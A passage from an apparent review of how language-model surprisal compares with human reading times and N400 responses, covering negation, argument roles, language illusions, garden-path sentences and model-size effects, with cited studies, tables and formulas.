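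For negation, Shivagunde and colleagues counted how often adding *not* changed a model's first guess. For BERT large, this happened 33% of the time on the original set, 54% on the template set and 40% on the GPT-3 set. They suggest that the earlier finding about BERT may have been a product of the small sample. But their measure counts any change, even if the new guess makes the sentence false. In Ettinger's examples, BERT large's first guess was *bird* after "A robin is a" and *robin* after "A robin is not a". That counts as sensitivity to negation, although "A robin is not a robin" is false. The larger sets therefore show that *not* affects BERT's predictions, but they don't show that BERT uses the word's meaning.

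### Closest to the N400, furthest from the right answer

*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) compared role reversal with two other changes, using sentences from earlier N400 experiments.

| Change | Plausible | Implausible | Clear N400 difference in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the nouns (120 pairs) | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served | no |
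| Change the verb form (96 pairs) | the meal was devoured | the meal was devouring | no |
| Replace a noun (120 pairs) | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | yes |

They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and two each of BERT and RoBERTa. For each pair, they subtracted the verb's surprisal in the plausible sentence from its surprisal in the implausible one. The swap had a smaller effect than the replacement, as it does on the N400. In the smallest GPT-2 the swap had no effect, while the larger models distinguished the two orders better.

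Whether that is good or bad depends on the human result chosen as the standard:

| Model result | Compared with the N400 | Compared with considered judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2: *served* equally surprising in both orders | match | failure |
| RoBERTa large: *served* less surprising in the right order | mismatch | success |
| BERT: *bird* preferred to *tree* after "A robin is not a" | match | failure |

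The smallest GPT-2 stops resembling people when the verb form changes. People's N400 barely responds to *devouring* after *meal*, but in every model this change had the largest effect of the three. Lee and colleagues conclude that people, unlike the models, handle the two kinds of role error in the same way. The comparison is a little unfair because the swap compares one word in two contexts, whereas the change of verb form compares two different words, and *devoured* may simply be more common after *was*. A probe of the models' internal activity could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly, but it only had to distinguish *-ed* from *-ing*.

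They also tested whether the smallest GPT-2 loses the information about who is doing what. An attention head is a part of a model that sets how much each earlier word contributes to processing the current one. At *served*, the head most focused on the subject gave the subject 0.53 of its attention on average and the object 0.18, and these figures hardly changed when the nouns swapped places. So the information about roles seems to be available, but the model makes little use of it when predicting the verb. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they picked that head for its focus on subjects.

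The delayed sentences would be a stricter test. If a model resembles readers, adding *that evening* before the verb should increase the effect of the swap, and adding a related phrase should increase it less.

### Sentences that only seem to make sense

Language illusions are sentences that people accept although something is wrong with them. In *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) tested language models on three kinds.

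"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine at first, but the comparison doesn't make sense because it is between a number of people and *I*, which isn't a number.

People overwhelmingly understand "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that we shouldn't ignore even trivial head injuries. Its literal meaning is the opposite. "No mistake is too small to be corrected" means that we should correct even the smallest mistakes, so by the same pattern, the first sentence means that we should ignore even the most trivial head injuries.

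The third kind depends on *ever*, which usually needs a negative word in the right place. "No hunter will ever shoot a bear" is fine. In "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear", *no* is inside the clause about the villagers, so it can't allow *ever* in the main clause. People accept sentences like this only when they judge in a hurry or read word by word.

There were 32 items for each illusion, and each item included an illusion sentence, a good control and a bad control. A model showed the illusion if it found the illusion sentence less surprising than the bad control. Zhang and colleagues measured surprisal at one critical word and also the perplexity of the whole sentence, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal of its *N* words:

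$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(w_i)}$$

The four models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3, usually separated the good controls from the bad ones, but none showed all three illusions on either measure. The Russia illusion appeared only in perplexity, and only for BERT and RoBERTa. The other two appeared only in surprisal, and only RoBERTa and GPT-3 showed the head-injury illusion.

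Even these partial matches are doubtful. One illusion sentence of the Russia type was "More teenagers have used Tiktok than I have", and its bad control was "Many teenagers have installed Tiktok more than I have". The control has a different verb and word order, either of which could raise its perplexity. In the *ever* sentences, people do not experience the illusion when *never* replaces *no* in the misleading position, but all four models still gave *ever* a lower surprisal in those sentences than in the bad control. The models were probably responding to any earlier negative word, regardless of its position.

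Resisting an illusion doesn't show that a model understands the sentence either. Dario Paape had suggested that models work out the literal meaning of head-injury sentences better than people do. But when Zhang and colleagues added another *not*, as in "too trivial to not be ignored", the models favoured the implausible versions over the plausible ones, apparently because they mishandled the multiple negatives.

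In a later test, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compared how DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, handled sentences like the one about Russia and ordinary controls. In one of five runs, the illusions made its reasoning longer by an average of roughly 970 to 1,820 tokens (95% confidence interval), compared with 165 to 303 for sentences that mislead readers about their grammar. The longer reasoning is closer to the trouble people have when someone asks them what the Russia sentence means than to their first response, which is to accept it.

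### The apple Megan didn't eat

*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer match between models and people, using short Dutch stories. In one, Megan finds a bowl of fruit in a hotel lobby. She eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. *Again* is wrong because she hasn't eaten one before. Yet in an earlier eye-tracking study by Kloostra and colleagues, people read such endings faster when the story had mentioned an uneaten apple. In one experiment, they also rated these stories as more acceptable.

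The first set has 36 stories in four versions each. The second has 36 stories in eight versions each, and its stories involve two people, such as a manager and an assistant who each eat a piece of fruit. The table gives the average surprisal (in bits) of "an apple" after *again* for two of the ten models, GEITje (7 billion parameters) and a Dutch GPT-Neo (125 million). The "other fruit" is the one Megan left or the one the assistant ate.

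| Fruit eaten earlier by the same person | Other fruit | Megan: GEITje | Megan: GPT-Neo | Manager: GEITje | Manager: GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | apple | 3.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| apple | pear | 4.7 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 9.4 |
| pear | apple | 8.5 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| pear | pear | 17.4 | 13.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |

The third row shows the illusion. Its ending is as wrong as the one in the fourth row, but the irrelevant apple makes it far less surprising. For GEITje, the difference is 9 bits in the Megan stories. All ten models showed this pattern in both sets.

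The fourth row is also the only one in which the story hasn't mentioned an apple, so repetition of the word may explain much of the effect, as with the oar in the boating story. The second and third rows make a better comparison, because the story mentions an apple once in each. GEITje's surprisal was about 4 bits higher for the wrong ending than for the right one in both sets, so its predictions depended on the facts of the story as well as the words. For GPT-Neo the difference was 0.9 bits in the Megan stories and 0.1 in the others. Its predictions hardly depended on which person had eaten the apple, just as those of the smallest GPT-2 hardly depended on who had served whom.

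Takmaz and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2. They switched off the 25 attention heads that behaved most differently in the third and fourth rows. This changed surprisal in every version of the Megan stories except the one that didn't mention an apple. They suggest that these heads track what *again* refers back to, but heads that merely copy earlier words could produce the same result.

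Surprisal also predicted how long people looked at the phrase containing *apple*. In the Megan stories, though, GEITje's surprisal did not reliably improve predictions of reading times once the analysis included which fruits each story had mentioned. Surprisal and reading times differed between versions in the same way, but surprisal explained nothing beyond those differences. Models also don't match people on all such illusions. Takmaz and colleagues cite another 2026 study with mixed results on agreement errors, such as "the key to the cabinets are on the shelf".

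### Correct answers or human ones

People often let that error about the key pass. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a model should do the same or follow the grammar.

One reason to score models against the correct answer, even when people get it wrong, is that human errors can have causes other than not knowing the language. Hardly anyone can follow "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" on a first reading, although it is grammatical. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that readers know the grammar but run out of working memory. There is no reason for a test of what a model knows about language to reward it for imitating that limit. A model that overlooks *not* is also worse for practical purposes, even if people make the same mistake.

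Some researchers want models to give the human answer because they are studying how people read, and a model that never misses an anomaly can't help explain why readers do. Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, add that people's shortcuts save effort, and that models with similar shortcuts might need less computing power. They wrote 7,680 test items and collected answers from 304 English speakers, who read sentences such as "The ball kicked the boy" and then answered questions such as "Did the boy kick the ball?". The speakers' accuracy was 93% when a sentence contained one statement, 86% with two, and 81% with three. Versions of BERT with fewer layers and attention heads performed much like the full model, which suggests that this kind of reading doesn't need a deep network.

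Their data also show that the human answer is hard to determine. Earlier studies had found that people misread implausible sentences as plausible ones, but here accuracy was almost the same for plausible sentences (88%) and implausible ones (85%). Accuracy differed more between questions whose right answer was yes (97%) and those whose right answer was no (77%). A benchmark built on these responses would partly reward models for tending to answer yes. The N400 is also an unstable standard, since a neutral phrase before the verb is enough to change it.

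The correct answer isn't always obvious either. According to the noisy-channel theory of comprehension, readers allow for mistakes in what they read and work out what the writer probably meant:

$$P(\text{meaning} \mid \text{sentence}) \propto P(\text{meaning}) \times P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{meaning})$$

Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, used a calculation of this kind to predict how strongly people would fall for different sentences like the one about Russia. The same reasoning makes the usual reading of the head-injury sentence sensible, because hardly anyone would advise ignoring head injuries and it is easy to lose track of that many negatives while writing. A model that took the sentence literally would interpret the grammar correctly but miss what the writer meant.

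For a test of general ability, people's considered judgement is the better standard, with a note on sentences whose literal and intended meanings differ. A test of how closely a model resembles a human reader has to specify which human response is measured and when. It also needs sentences that don't fool people, such as those with *never*, because a model that accepts everything will show every illusion. Averaging the two scores would hide what each one measures, since a model that learns who served whom will score higher on the first test but match the N400 less closely on the second.

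## Comparing model surprisal with the size of human effects

A model can correctly assign more surprisal to an odd word than to a normal one and still badly mispredict how much the odd word slows people down. Most tests so far check only which of two words gets the higher probability. To check the size of an effect, researchers also have to convert bits of surprisal into milliseconds of reading time.

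### Converting bits into milliseconds

According to surprisal theory, an extra bit of surprisal costs a reader the same amount of time in an easy sentence as in a hard one. Researchers can therefore work out the cost of a bit from ordinary sentences and apply it to experimental ones. They have the same people read both kinds, and then:

1. run the model on all the sentences and record the surprisal of each word
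2. fit a regression to the reading times for the ordinary sentences, which gives a rate in milliseconds per bit after allowing for each word's length, frequency and position
3. multiply this rate by the difference in surprisal between the experimental conditions
4. compare the result with the slowdown that people showed

If β is the rate and *w* the critical word, the third step is

$$\text{predicted slowdown} = \beta \times \left[S(w \mid \text{odd context}) - S(w \mid \text{normal context})\right]$$

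The rate should come from the ordinary sentences alone. A regression that also included the experimental sentences would fit the rate partly to the slowdown it is meant to predict, so a good match would prove little.

Suppose a model gives *carrots* a surprisal of 9 bits after the remark about hungry cats and 5 bits after the vegetarian premise. Suppose also that in ordinary sentences, first-pass time rises by 3 ms per bit of surprisal and total time by 5 ms. These numbers are invented, but the last row of the table comes from Ferguson and Sanford's first experiment.

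| | First-pass time | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in surprisal due to the premise (invented) | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Rate (invented) | 3 ms per bit | 5 ms per bit |
| Predicted saving | 12 ms | 20 ms |
| Observed saving | −1 ms | 119 ms |

For total time, this model would predict the right direction but only a sixth of the size of the effect. It could not predict the full effect at that rate, because even if the premise made *carrots* certain, surprisal would fall by only 9 bits, which would reduce the predicted time by 45 ms.

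### Ungrammatical sentences

*A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (Wilcox, Vani and Levy, 2021) compared sizes in this way for 16 sets of sentences. Nearly all the sets paired grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, such as "The lawyers next to the mayor is very organized". Participants built each sentence by choosing between its next word and a distractor, and the experimenters timed each choice. At the critical words, the distractor was a made-up word, because an ungrammatical sentence would otherwise have left people with no right choice.

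People and models showed the expected direction of the effects about equally well, but all four models underestimated the size of the human slowdowns. GPT-2 came closest, with predictions that were 95 ms too small on average, compared with 126 ms for the worst model. GPT-2's predictions used a rate of 12 ms per bit of surprisal. That rate would have to be about four times as high for the predictions to fall within the range of the human results in 90% of the tests.

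Wilcox and colleagues had included the critical words when they estimated these rates, which, if anything, should have favoured the models. They then repeated the analysis with rates estimated only from the other words. The predictions for critical words were off by an average of 163 ms in grammatical sentences and 244 ms in ungrammatical ones.

### Garden-path sentences

The largest datasets use garden-path sentences, which mislead readers about their structure. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", most people first assume that the girl is feeding the lamb. When they reach *remained*, they learn that someone fed the lamb to the girl. Adding *who was* before *fed* removes the ambiguity, so experimenters can compare reading times for *remained* in the two versions. These sentences are a good test because they cause large slowdowns and because Hale proposed surprisal partly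 to explain them.

Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people for *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. Each person read 52 experimental sentences and 40 ordinary ones from a collection of published texts. Nobody read more than four sentences of any one type, because people get used to odd structures.

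In self-paced reading, difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next, so the regression also included the surprisal of the three preceding words. For the smallest GPT-2, each extra bit of surprisal added 1.12 ms to the reading time of the word itself, 1.12 ms to the next word, 0.58 ms to the second word after it and 0.24 ms to the third, about 3 ms in all. The table shows the slowdown on the word just after the critical word, where most of the effects were largest.

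| Sentence (critical word in italics) | Observed slowdown | Observed divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb *remained* relatively calm | 202 ms | about 30 |
| The girl found the lamb *remained* relatively calm | 64 ms | 10 |
| Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors *stops* working | 57 ms | 7 |
| Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who *decides* almost everything | 27 ms | 5 |

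A third type of garden path, "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm", slowed people by 150 ms. The three types therefore slowed people by very different amounts, but GPT-2 and an older recurrent network predicted similar slowdowns for all three. Assuming a larger slowdown per unit of surprisal would not fix this, because it would raise all three predictions by the same proportion.

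The extra time did not always help readers. After sentences like the first one in the table, they correctly answered only 44% of questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?"

The third sentence in the table is the most relevant to anomalies, because no rereading will make *stops* fit. Even here, surprisal predicted only a seventh of the slowdown. Huang and colleagues suggest that people spent less time on these errors than on the harder garden paths because they took the errors for typos or thought they had misremembered the subject.

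### Moving on and looking back

A self-paced reading time covers everything between two button presses, so it can't separate the time spent recognising a word from the time spent recovering after a wrong guess about the sentence. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read the same experimental sentences. They analysed cases where a reader's eyes moved on from a word separately from cases where the eyes went back. Their predictions came from 409 sets of surprisal estimates, produced by models that differed in design, size and training.

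The table gives the average effect for the three types of garden path, with the largest effect that any of the selected models predicted.

| Measure | Critical word: people | Critical word: model | Next word: people | Next word: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word, when the eyes then moved on | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often readers looked back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
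| Time taken to get past the word, when readers looked back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers moved straight on, surprisal accounted for most of the 17 ms slowdown, and perhaps all of it, given the margin of error of 6 to 27 ms. The main exception was the word after *remained* in sentences like the one about the girl who was fed the lamb, where readers slowed by 33 ms but GPT-2 predicted 11 ms. When readers looked back, the largest predictions were 11 to 20 times too small.

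A better estimate of the rate would not account for this difference. The highest rate for the last measure was 12.4 ms per bit, and no word in the experimental sentences had a surprisal above 25 bits in the model that gave this rate. If the critical word's surprisal rose from 0 to 25 bits, the predicted slowdown would be 25 × 12.4 = 310 ms, but the lowest plausible value for the human effect on the next word was above 400 ms.

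Perhaps the relationship is curved, so that each extra bit slows readers more when surprisal is already high. To test this, Timkey and colleagues compared garden-path sentences with ordinary ones at words of equal surprisal. When readers looked back from the word after one with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, they took an average of 802 ms to get past that next word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences. No single curve can fit both figures. They conclude that surprisal accounts for the time routine reading takes, but not the extra time readers need to notice and repair a mistake.

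In the first cat experiment, the anomaly also mainly affected rereading, but the reason may be different. A reader of the garden-path sentence has to find a new structure, while a reader of the cat sentence has understood the structure and is trying to work out why someone would feed a cat carrots.

### Could a different model predict the slowdown?

The gap could also arise because models assign different probabilities than people do. Two studies from 2026 changed the models to see whether the predictions would improve.

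The first, by Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested whether models keep more readings of a sentence open than people do. If *s* stands for a possible reading of the words so far, the probability of the next word is an average over readings:

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{s} P(w \mid s, \text{context})\,P(s \mid \text{context})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reading in which the girl feeds the lamb has a probability of 0.95 and gives *remained* a probability of 0.0001. The correct reading has a probability of 0.05 and gives *remained* a probability of 0.01. The weighted average probability of *remained* is about 0.0006, which is a surprisal of 10.7 bits. For a reader who has dropped the correct reading, the probability is 0.0001, or 13.3 bits, so that reader should slow down more.

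To control how many analyses of a sentence a model keeps at a time, they used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's structure along with its words. They varied the limit from 1 to 1,000 analyses. Garden-path effects were larger with 2 to 10 analyses than with 1,000. The effects were smallest with a single analysis, because that analysis was often poor even for the unambiguous sentence, which gave *remained* a high surprisal in both versions.

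None of these settings predicted a slowdown close to the human one, and neither did removing every analysis in which someone feeds the lamb to the girl. The models gave *remained* too much probability even under the wrong reading, which makes the word ungrammatical. In the invented example, dropping the correct reading adds 2.6 bits, which predicts a slowdown of only about 5 ms at 2 ms per bit, but people took over 300 ms longer on *remained* and the next two words. Keeping fewer analyses also made the models fit reading times for the ordinary sentences worse.

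In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the garden-path sentences from the 2,000-reader study so that its surprisal better predicted people's reading times. They then tested it on new sentences with different ambiguous verbs and critical words. The table shows how much of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 predicted on the word after the critical one.

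| Test sentence | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained... | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained... | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained... | 15% | 73% |

The model also ranked the three types in the same order as people. Training on the first type alone raised the predicted slowdown for the second from about 10 to 52 ms and for the third from 18 to 49 ms, so what the model learned was not limited to one structure. Its accuracy on the *BLiMP* grammar pairs fell only from 82% to 80%. It predicted reading times for ordinary texts better than before, but became worse at predicting the texts themselves, by about 0.6 bits per token on a set of stories.

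Such training could make surprisal fit any difference in reading times, so Yoshida and colleagues tried it on one that surprisal theory is not expected to explain. People read *attacked* more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", probably because they have to recall *reporter* from further back in the sentence. After fine-tuning, the best model predicted only 22% of this difference, and most of the models became worse at predicting ordinary reading times.

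The garden-path result shows that a language model's surprisal can predict most of the slowdown. It is weaker evidence that people slow down because of surprisal, since after fine-tuning the model's probabilities come both from how people use words and from the kind of reading times that the theory is meant to explain.

The self-paced times used for training also combine forward reading with recovery from mistakes. GPT-2's original surprisal came close to predicting the slowdown of readers who did not look back at earlier words. A model fine-tuned to give *remained* a much higher surprisal would probably overestimate that slowdown, and changing a single probability cannot correct the predictions for both measures. Testing the fine-tuned model on the eye-tracking data would show whether it does overestimate the slowdown.

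### Why larger models fit reading times worse

Replacing GPT-2 with a larger model widens the gap between predicted and human effects. In the eye-tracking study, models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects. A similar problem appears in ordinary text, where researchers usually measure fit rather than effect size. Fit is how much adding a model's surprisal to a regression improves its predictions of reading times.

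Early studies found that surprisal from better language models fit human reading times more closely. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) found the reverse in 17 newer models with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. It compared surprisal with self-paced reading times for stories and eye-tracking data for newspaper editorials. In each of the three model families, the fit got steadily worse as the models got larger.

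The larger models underestimated reading times most for nouns and adjectives, and also for names. A model trained on a large part of the web may assign a high probability to a minor politician's surname after the first name, but most readers don't expect it, so they spend longer on it than the model's surprisal suggests. *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* reports the same pattern in the GPT-2 and Llama families, concentrated in rare content words.

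Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times in ordinary text depend mainly on the previous word or two. An n-gram probability is the chance of a word given only the few words before it, one word for a bigram and two for a trigram. The surprisal of the Pythia models fits reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training, around when it most resembles bigram and trigram surprisal. With further training, the models use distant context more, and the fit declines.

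The same pattern held in two other model families. The more a model's surprisal resembled bigram surprisal, the better it matched first-pass times, with a correlation between 0.97 and 0.99 across families and datasets. However, something else that changes during training could cause both the resemblance and the better match. At their best, neural models also matched reading times slightly better than simple word counts did, so bigrams probably don't fully explain the match.

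Michaelov and Levy offer a reason based on timing. Readers usually spend less than 250 ms on a word, and the brain needs more than 100 ms to prepare an eye movement. They estimate that readers decide to leave a word at most 450 ms after their eyes landed on the previous one. The N400 to that previous word is then still under way, and the brain's later responses to it have not begun. Readers therefore often have to move their eyes before they have fully combined the earlier words into a meaning.

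### Why the N400 favours better models

Stronger models predict the N400 better. Michaelov and Levy cite a 2026 study by Michaelov and Bergen titled *Better language models better model the N400, but not reading time*. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) describes earlier work in which larger models predicted neural measures better but often predicted reading times worse. In *The more human-like the language model, the more surprisal is the best*, a comparison of 43 models, the two that best predicted the N400 had 6 to 7 billion parameters. One was an OPT model, and within that family the 125-million-parameter version had fit reading times best.

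The timing argument may explain this too. In EEG experiments, words usually appear more slowly than people would read them. By the time the N400 to *carrots* begins, the reader has had time to combine the earlier words, so a model that uses the whole context well has an advantage. Many N400 experiments also use sentences designed to make the context matter.

Converting bits into microvolts is harder than converting them into milliseconds. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* compared several curves relating surprisal to N400 amplitude on six datasets. A curve that flattens as surprisal rises fitted clearly better than a straight line on three of them, and the straight line fitted better on one. If the curve flattens, a jump from 15 to 20 bits adds less to the N400 than a jump from 5 to 10. A fixed rate of microvolts per bit, estimated from fairly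 predictable words, would then overestimate the response to very odd ones.

The model that best fits ordinary reading times may be a poor choice for an experiment about premises, such as the one with the cat sentences. A bigram model predicts *carrots* only from the previous word, *of*, so the vegetarian premise can't affect its prediction. That happens to match the first-pass times in the first cat experiment, which the premise didn't change. But a bigram model could never reproduce the effect of the premise on rereading, or the N400 results for dogs with gills.

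### Applying the method to anomalies and false premises

The experimental sentences in these studies all test grammar. They include ungrammatical words, but no anomalous or counterfactual content such as stamps that discover cures or vegetarian cats. The tests of counterfactual sentences described earlier mostly counted how often a model preferred the right word. For the peanut story, Michaelov and colleagues checked whether the context weakened or reversed the model's preference, which also tests the direction of an effect rather than its size.

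Takmaz and colleagues came closer to this comparison by using surprisal to predict reading times for their stories about uneaten apples. But they estimated the slowdown per unit of surprisal from those same stories. That estimate already reflects whatever slowdown the stories caused, so it can't show whether the slowdown is larger than ordinary reading would suggest.

*Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* describes earlier work in which surprisal accounted for many human N400 responses but overestimated some and underestimated others. The mismatches included responses to anomalies in the events described and to errors in word form. For garden paths, by contrast, surprisal mostly underestimates the human effect.

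To run the test on the cat sentences, a researcher would need a rate from the same readers. Ferguson and Sanford's participants also read 82 unrelated sentences in the first experiment, which could supply one if the reading times for individual words still exist. Borrowing a rate from another study is risky because rates can vary with the task. GPT-2's rate was 12 ms per bit when people had to choose each word, but about 1 ms per bit on the word itself when they pressed a button to continue.

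The original experiments are also too small to test a prediction about first-pass times. With 368 readers, the margin of error on the early garden-path effect was about 10 ms either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of readers, so with 36 readers it would be roughly 30 ms. An experiment that small could not distinguish the 12 ms in the invented example from zero or from an effect three times as large.

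The effect is larger in total reading time, but much of it comes from rereading, which surprisal predicted worst in the garden-path sentences. If the same is true of anomalies, a model could use the vegetarian premise just as people do and still predict only a fraction of the 119 ms by which it reduced their reading time. Recording eye movements and EEG together would help separate the initial response to an anomaly from rereading. Timkey and colleagues describe one such study, in which anomalous words at the end of a sentence always produced an N400, but a large P600 followed only when the reader looked back.

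## What a match or mismatch with human data shows

Suppose GPT-3 assigns a higher probability to *cabbages* as food for vegetarian cats, and readers also eventually favor the vegetarian option. A researcher could conclude that the model understands the premise, that it processes sentences as people do, or that people rely on little more than word association. Each conclusion needs different evidence. A mismatch is just as ambiguous, since the model may lack some knowledge, may have it without using it to predict words, or may predict words better than any reader can.

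### When a model behaves like people

A match is evidence of understanding only if a model without that understanding would probably have failed. What counts is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{model uses the premise})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{model uses only association})}$$

In the template items about vegetarian cats, a model that used the premise and a model that used only association would both choose *cabbages*, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the choice is little evidence for either explanation. In the moon-landing sentences, association favours *America* after the false premise. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that used the premise would choose *Russia* 90% of the time and a model that used only association would choose it 10% of the time. A single choice of *Russia* then multiplies the odds that the model used the premise by nine. The sentences about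 dogs with gills would be a safer test still, because a model is less likely to have memorised their endings.

Even a detailed match in errors is weak evidence of a shared process. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and language models the same questions about garden-path sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". People correctly answered 95% of simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37% of questions such as whether the man hunted the deer. They often said he did, though the sentence doesn't state this. They did better when the clauses came in the opposite order, when the noun was something the man was unlikely to hunt, such as *the child*, and when the verb was one like *washed*, which makes sense without an object. The models, especially the stronger ones,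 showed similar patterns. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78% correct.

People and models may give the same wrong answers for different reasons. People saw each word for 400 milliseconds and couldn't go back, while the models had access to the whole sentence when they answered, so the match doesn't show that both make the same initial mistake and fail to correct it. Part of the match also has a simpler explanation, which is that if a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, he is probably hunting the deer. People correctly answered whether he was hunting the deer only 20% of the time, even when the order of the clauses prevented any misreading.

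Conclusions about people are harder to draw from a model's success. The word-vector results weakened the peanut study as evidence that readers imagine the scene, but they didn't rule out that readers do. Wilcox and colleagues use GPT-2 in a similar way in the debate over whether children are born with knowledge of grammar. One argument for inborn knowledge assumes that no general-purpose learner would learn the right rules from the language children hear. A network that learns a rule from text weakens that assumption, but it doesn't show how children learn the rule.

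### When a model differs from people

Sometimes the test itself produces the mismatch. In a 2006 study by van Gompel and colleagues, people read a garden-path sentence, such as one that at first seems to say that a man hunted a deer, and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% when a comma in the first sentence prevented the misreading. The abandoned misreading apparently still influenced how people completed the fragment.

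Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, repeated the comparison with 12 models, and seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models reliably showed the opposite effect. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the garden path lowered the share of completions with an object by 17.6 percentage points. Punctuation caused this reversal. After a sentence without a comma, the models often wrote another garden-path sentence without one, whereas the human participants had answered aloud and so used no punctuation. When Ding left out those completions, all 12 models showed the human pattern.

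Even in a sound test, a wrong preference may not mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that base models' surprisal separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, although these models seem unable to judge grammaticality when asked. For impossible events, however, a probe did better than sentence probabilities. A claim that a model lacks some knowledge is therefore convincing only when several methods fail to find it, and even then a better method might find it.

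The third explanation is that models predict too well. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) blame the declining fit to reading times on models' extensive training data, their long-term memory for examples in that data, and their short-term memory for the current text. This explains only mismatches in which a word is more predictable to the model than to people. It can account for the surname that a large model predicts and most readers don't, but not for BERT's preference for *bird* after "A robin is not a", or for models that prefer *medication* to *guest* as the discoverer of a cure. It also at most partly explains garden paths, because surprisal alone couldn't account for the time readers spent looking back.

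### Why readers and models diverge

A reader starts responding to *carrots* within a fraction of a second and may keep responding over several returns to the word. A model gives the word one probability. That probability can predict a small effect on first-pass time and a large effect on total time if each measure has its own conversion rate. But it can't predict no effect on first-pass time and a clear effect on total time, unless surprisal has no influence on first-pass times.

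Most language models can't reread the way people do. When a left-to-right transformer reaches a word, it computes lists of numbers to represent it. The model can use these numbers when it processes later words, but it can't change them. A model that writes out its reasoning can return to a sentence, and some researchers treat the length of that reasoning as comparable to human response time. Shah and colleagues warn that the written reasoning may misrepresent what produced the answer, and that its length may partly reflect the model's writing style.

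Language models and people also differ in memory and experience. A transformer can draw on the exact word *vegetarians* from 17 words back, while a reader may remember only the gist. Wilcox and colleagues estimate that GPT-2's 8 billion tokens of training text amount to about eight human lifetimes of language, assuming that a child hears 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a person would need about 27,000 years to hear the 300 billion tokens used to train the Pythia models. Models can be trained on less text, and Wilcox and colleagues cite a version of GPT-2 trained on about as much language as a four-year-old has heard.

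Differences between readers create a less obvious problem. Suppose half of a group expects *carrots* with a probability of 1/2 and the other half with a probability of 1/512. Their surprisals are 1 and 9 bits, an average of 5. A model that matched the group's average probability would give *carrots* a probability of about 1/4, or 2 bits. If each person's reading time depends on that person's own surprisal, the model would predict less than half of the average slowdown. The error always goes in this direction, because for any set of probabilities

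$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_i \;\geq\; -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)$$

This could explain some of the gap between surprisal and human slowdowns, but measuring its share would require each reader's own expectations.

### Can a model's layers stand in for time?

A language model computes its predictions in a series of steps called layers. Each layer revises the lists of numbers that represent the words, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a probability. If early layers corresponded to a reader's first response and late layers to slower responses, the model would provide a series of predictions for each word instead of one.

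Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, looked for anomalies layer by layer. They ran 1,000 ordinary sentences through a model and recorded each word's list of numbers at every layer. They then measured how unusual each list *y* from a new sentence was by comparison:

$$G_L = -\log p(y \mid \mu_L, \Sigma_L)$$

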